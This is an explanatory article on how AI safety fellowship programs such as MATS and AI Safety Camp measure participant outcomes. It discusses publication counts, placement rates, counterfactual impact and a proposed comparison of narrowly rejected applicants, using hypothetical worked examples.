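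In its 2025 survey, MATS recorded respondents' type of employer, with academia separate from AI safety organizations. Counting only those at safety organizations would therefore miss anyone doing safety research at a university. That could be at most five people, because the other 101 of the 106 respondents were at safety organizations. The omission would matter more for a program like PIBBSS, whose fellows often already have an academic career. Recording the employer and the type of work separately would solve most of the problem.

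### What counts as a publication

Arb Research counted publications in several ways for the same 101 participants in AI Safety Camp.

| What Arb counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any writing on AI or AI safety, including LessWrong posts | 67 | 66% |
| A publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
| A publication after the camp and none before it, ignoring the camp project and follow-on work | 21 | 21% |
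| The same, but without people who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 | 8% |

The broadest definition of success favors self-taught entrants who follow the safety community online, since anyone can write a forum post without a supervisor or a reviewer's approval. Counting only publications favors people with academic training. A machine learning student who published before the camp and never again would still count as a success. Under the narrowest definition, people with research experience in AI have a success rate of zero, however much they publish.

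The definition of publishing matters at MATS too. Adding up the cohorts in its 2025 survey gives about 68 of 106 respondents (64%) who had published something, but only about 35 (33%) who had a paper at a top conference. Switching definitions could reverse a comparison between backgrounds. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers publish, 15 of them at top conferences, and 50 of 100 doctoral students publish, 40 of them at top conferences. The engineers then have the higher rate for all publications (60% against 50%) but the lower rate for top-conference papers (15% against 40%).

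People in policy could score poorly on both measures. Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said governance work is largely explaining technical issues to non-experts through meetings, memos, briefs and reports. Someone who spends a year briefing officials may have a large effect without publishing anything.

### How long people have had

Recent graduates have had less time to publish, and citations take even longer to accumulate. According to MATS, alumni who finished with cohort 6.0 averaged 33 citations, those from 7.0 averaged 10.3, and those from 8.0 averaged 0.9, so ranking alumni by citations would mostly sort them by when they finished the program.

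Pooling cohorts can produce a false effect of background if the mix of entrants changes over time. MATS warns that changes in who applies partly explain changes in later outcomes. Suppose an early cohort of 100 has 20 PhD holders and a later cohort of 100 has 28. Within each cohort, the same share of PhD holders and others have published, 70% in the early cohort and 25% in the later one. In the pooled data, 21 of 48 PhD holders (44%) have published, compared with 74 of 152 others (49%).

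Comparing people within a cohort would give everyone the same amount of time to publish, but some fields are slower than others. A machine learning researcher can often submit a paper to a conference within months, while an economist may spend years getting an article into a journal. If both start on the same day and the organizers check their publications after a year, the economist may look unproductive.

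Measuring outcomes early could also hide an advantage of seniority. In his replies to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that its most important results, such as new research organizations and leading roles on safety teams, typically come 6 to 18 months after the program. If experienced people are more likely to start organizations, a survey at three months would miss much of what they achieve. MATS partly allows for this delay by calculating its placement rate only from alumni who graduated before a particular year.

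### Grants and jobs

Counting independent research and jobs together, as MATS did to reach its 78%, could hide a difference between backgrounds. For example, if 60 of 100 PhD holders had jobs and 10 were doing independent research on grants, while 35 of 100 other people had jobs and 35 were on grants, both groups would have a placement rate of 70%. But the PhD holders would be much more likely to have a job.

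A grant isn't always a worse outcome. One MATS respondent had about ten project ideas and wanted to pursue them independently. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Organizers who count independent research as placement would count both as placed for as long as their grants lasted.

The date of the survey also matters. A reader of Arb Research's assessment commented that he had gone from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then done independent research for about a year. He had funding for another eight and a half months. If he didn't find a job or another grant, he could count as a success in one survey and a failure in the next, with the same skills and degree.

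### People who would have moved anyway

A program can place a larger share of its experienced entrants in AI safety work but make more difference to newcomers. Suppose 80 of 100 experienced researchers and 50 of 100 newcomers work in AI safety after a program. If 70 of the researchers and 20 of the newcomers would have done so without it, the program added 10 researchers and 30 newcomers to the field.

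Organizers usually try to find out by asking alumni. In Arb Research's survey, besides the four people who called the camp pivotal, eight of the 24 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. One alumnus said its main benefit to him was social encouragement, which he guessed maybe a quarter of his cohort needed. Newcomers probably needed it more than people who already had colleagues in the field, but Arb doesn't break down the answers by experience.

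Alumni with different amounts of experience may also benefit in different ways. The program might help an experienced researcher join a safety team a year sooner, but asking only whether she would have joined without it would miss that gain. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are guesses, and a newcomer who has never written a paper may find it especially hard to estimate how long one would have taken.

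In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most significant result, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but willingness to work unpaid depends on savings as well as motivation. A software engineer who has earned a salary for ten years can afford it more easily than an equally committed recent graduate. Using this answer to identify people who would have entered the field anyway might therefore partly select for people who were older or richer.

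### What employers want

Placement also depends on which jobs exist. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations with money to hire may still turn juniors away. These organizations prefer people who can set their own research direction and contribute immediately.

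A junior fellow could therefore do excellent work and still not find a job. If safety teams had twice as many supervisors, the placement rate for juniors might rise without any change in the fellows or the training. A program that wants to know which entrants will do the best research needs to know whether employers prefer experience because it improves research or because it saves them time. The reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how likely she is to get a job.

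Experience helps most in jobs putting safety methods into a company's products. Making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions requires software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. AI companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. Interviewees also said that senior engineers use AI coding tools better, because they notice bad code that juniors accept. Many organizations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

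Degrees seem to matter less to these employers than having seen someone work. According to MATS, the strongest signal is having worked with a candidate directly, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague, which is more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor who is well known in AI safety might therefore help an entrant make up for not having a PhD. But some interviewees found that three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently.

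Policy employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how government institutions work, and that people gain much of this knowledge only by working there. A former civil servant with no technical degree might find a policy job more easily than a computer scientist with a doctorate, while the computer scientist might have the advantage for technical jobs. Averaging across all jobs would hide both advantages.

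MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study, and it spoke to fewer people about governance. It also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a useful way to find staff. Yams, Jones and colleagues wrote up a similar round of 31 interviews that MATS ran in 2024. When a reader asked how well those findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. Still, a shortage of supervisors would explain why experienced people do better at finding jobs, even if they are no better at research.

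### Why programs use these measures

Surveys are cheap and quick, and organizers can use the answers to improve a course. In MATS's 2024 survey, 46% of respondents wanted more connections to research collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations. MATS concluded that it could do more on both. It also learned that the mentors who had contributed least generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. These results are useful even if the respondents weren't typical. If several fellows complain that their mentor was never available, the organizers should probably look into it whether or not everyone else replied.

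Placement can be worth counting even when a fellow would have found a job without the program. Readers of *Do AI safety talent programmes work* pointed out that programs save employers time by identifying good candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent finding the same person.

Kidd's main defense is that AI may match human abilities across the board within a few years, so he is reluctant to use a cohort for an experiment and wait up to 18 months for the results. He also points out that the real aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, which nobody can observe directly in the near term, and that near-term substitutes "might be highly misleading". That is a good reason to be cautious about any evaluation, and it applies equally to the job and publication counts that programs already advertise.

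He says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. It hasn't published the results, so applicants can't use them to find out how people with their background did.

### Comparing applicants near the threshold

Programs could learn much more by looking up the people they narrowly rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. If the two groups had almost the same scores, a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program.

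Scores seem too imprecise to separate people near a cutoff. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The changes between his first and later ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37. He had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The organizers would first choose an outcome and a date. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as a second outcome. The organizers could find most of this in public profiles and conference proceedings, so the result wouldn't depend on who answered a survey. One reader worried that a program could run the study privately and share it only if the results were good. Another recommended publishing the definitions and planned analysis in advance, and having someone classify the outcomes without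 knowing which applicants were admitted. That person shouldn't see anyone's degree either.

To learn about the effect of background, the organizers would then publish each group's results separately. If the comparison worked perfectly, the invented program with 100 researchers and 100 newcomers would produce this table.

| Background | Accepted, now in AI safety | Narrowly rejected, now in AI safety | Difference |
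|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Newcomers | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The columns show that experience predicts success with or without the program, and the rows show how much the program added for each group. Most programs publish only the first column, with all groups combined.

MATS has suitable data because in summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. A study could compare the last people each mentors' team accepted with the first people it put on the waiting list. This would be better than comparing applicants on either side of the numeric cutoff for reaching the last stage. Mentors' teams almost never ranked people who had only just passed that cutoff, so comparing them with those just below it would not measure the program's effect.

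One cohort would be too small. With 63 people on each side of the comparison, about half of them successful, the program would need to raise the success rate by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing backgrounds would require an even larger difference. If a quarter of each side had PhDs, the program's effect on PhD holders would have to differ from its effect on everyone else by about 40 points to meet the same standard. Combining ten cohorts of that size from several programs or years would reduce the required difference to about 13 points.

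The results would also apply only to applicants near the threshold. Someone who works with ML4Good, which trains people for AI safety, objected that a 15-person course mostly exists for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but perhaps less so for starting an organization. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, and a comparison of borderline applicants would probably leave out a case like his.

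Rejection can also change what people do. The organizers of Yale EA's student fellowship suspected that the people they rejected became less interested in getting involved. If newcomers are more easily discouraged than experienced researchers, the study would exaggerate how much the program helps newcomers. But some rejected applicants will get into another fellowship, which would make the first program look less useful than it is. The organizers could at least record who did so.

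Kidd objected most strongly to a separate proposal to choose fellows partly by lottery. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thinks the best of them would accept only the strongest applicants. A study of past applicants avoids this problem because it doesn't affect who is admitted. The organizers would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and Thomas-Walters suggests asking for consent on future application forms. ML4Good has since published its own impact assessment and says it will aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.
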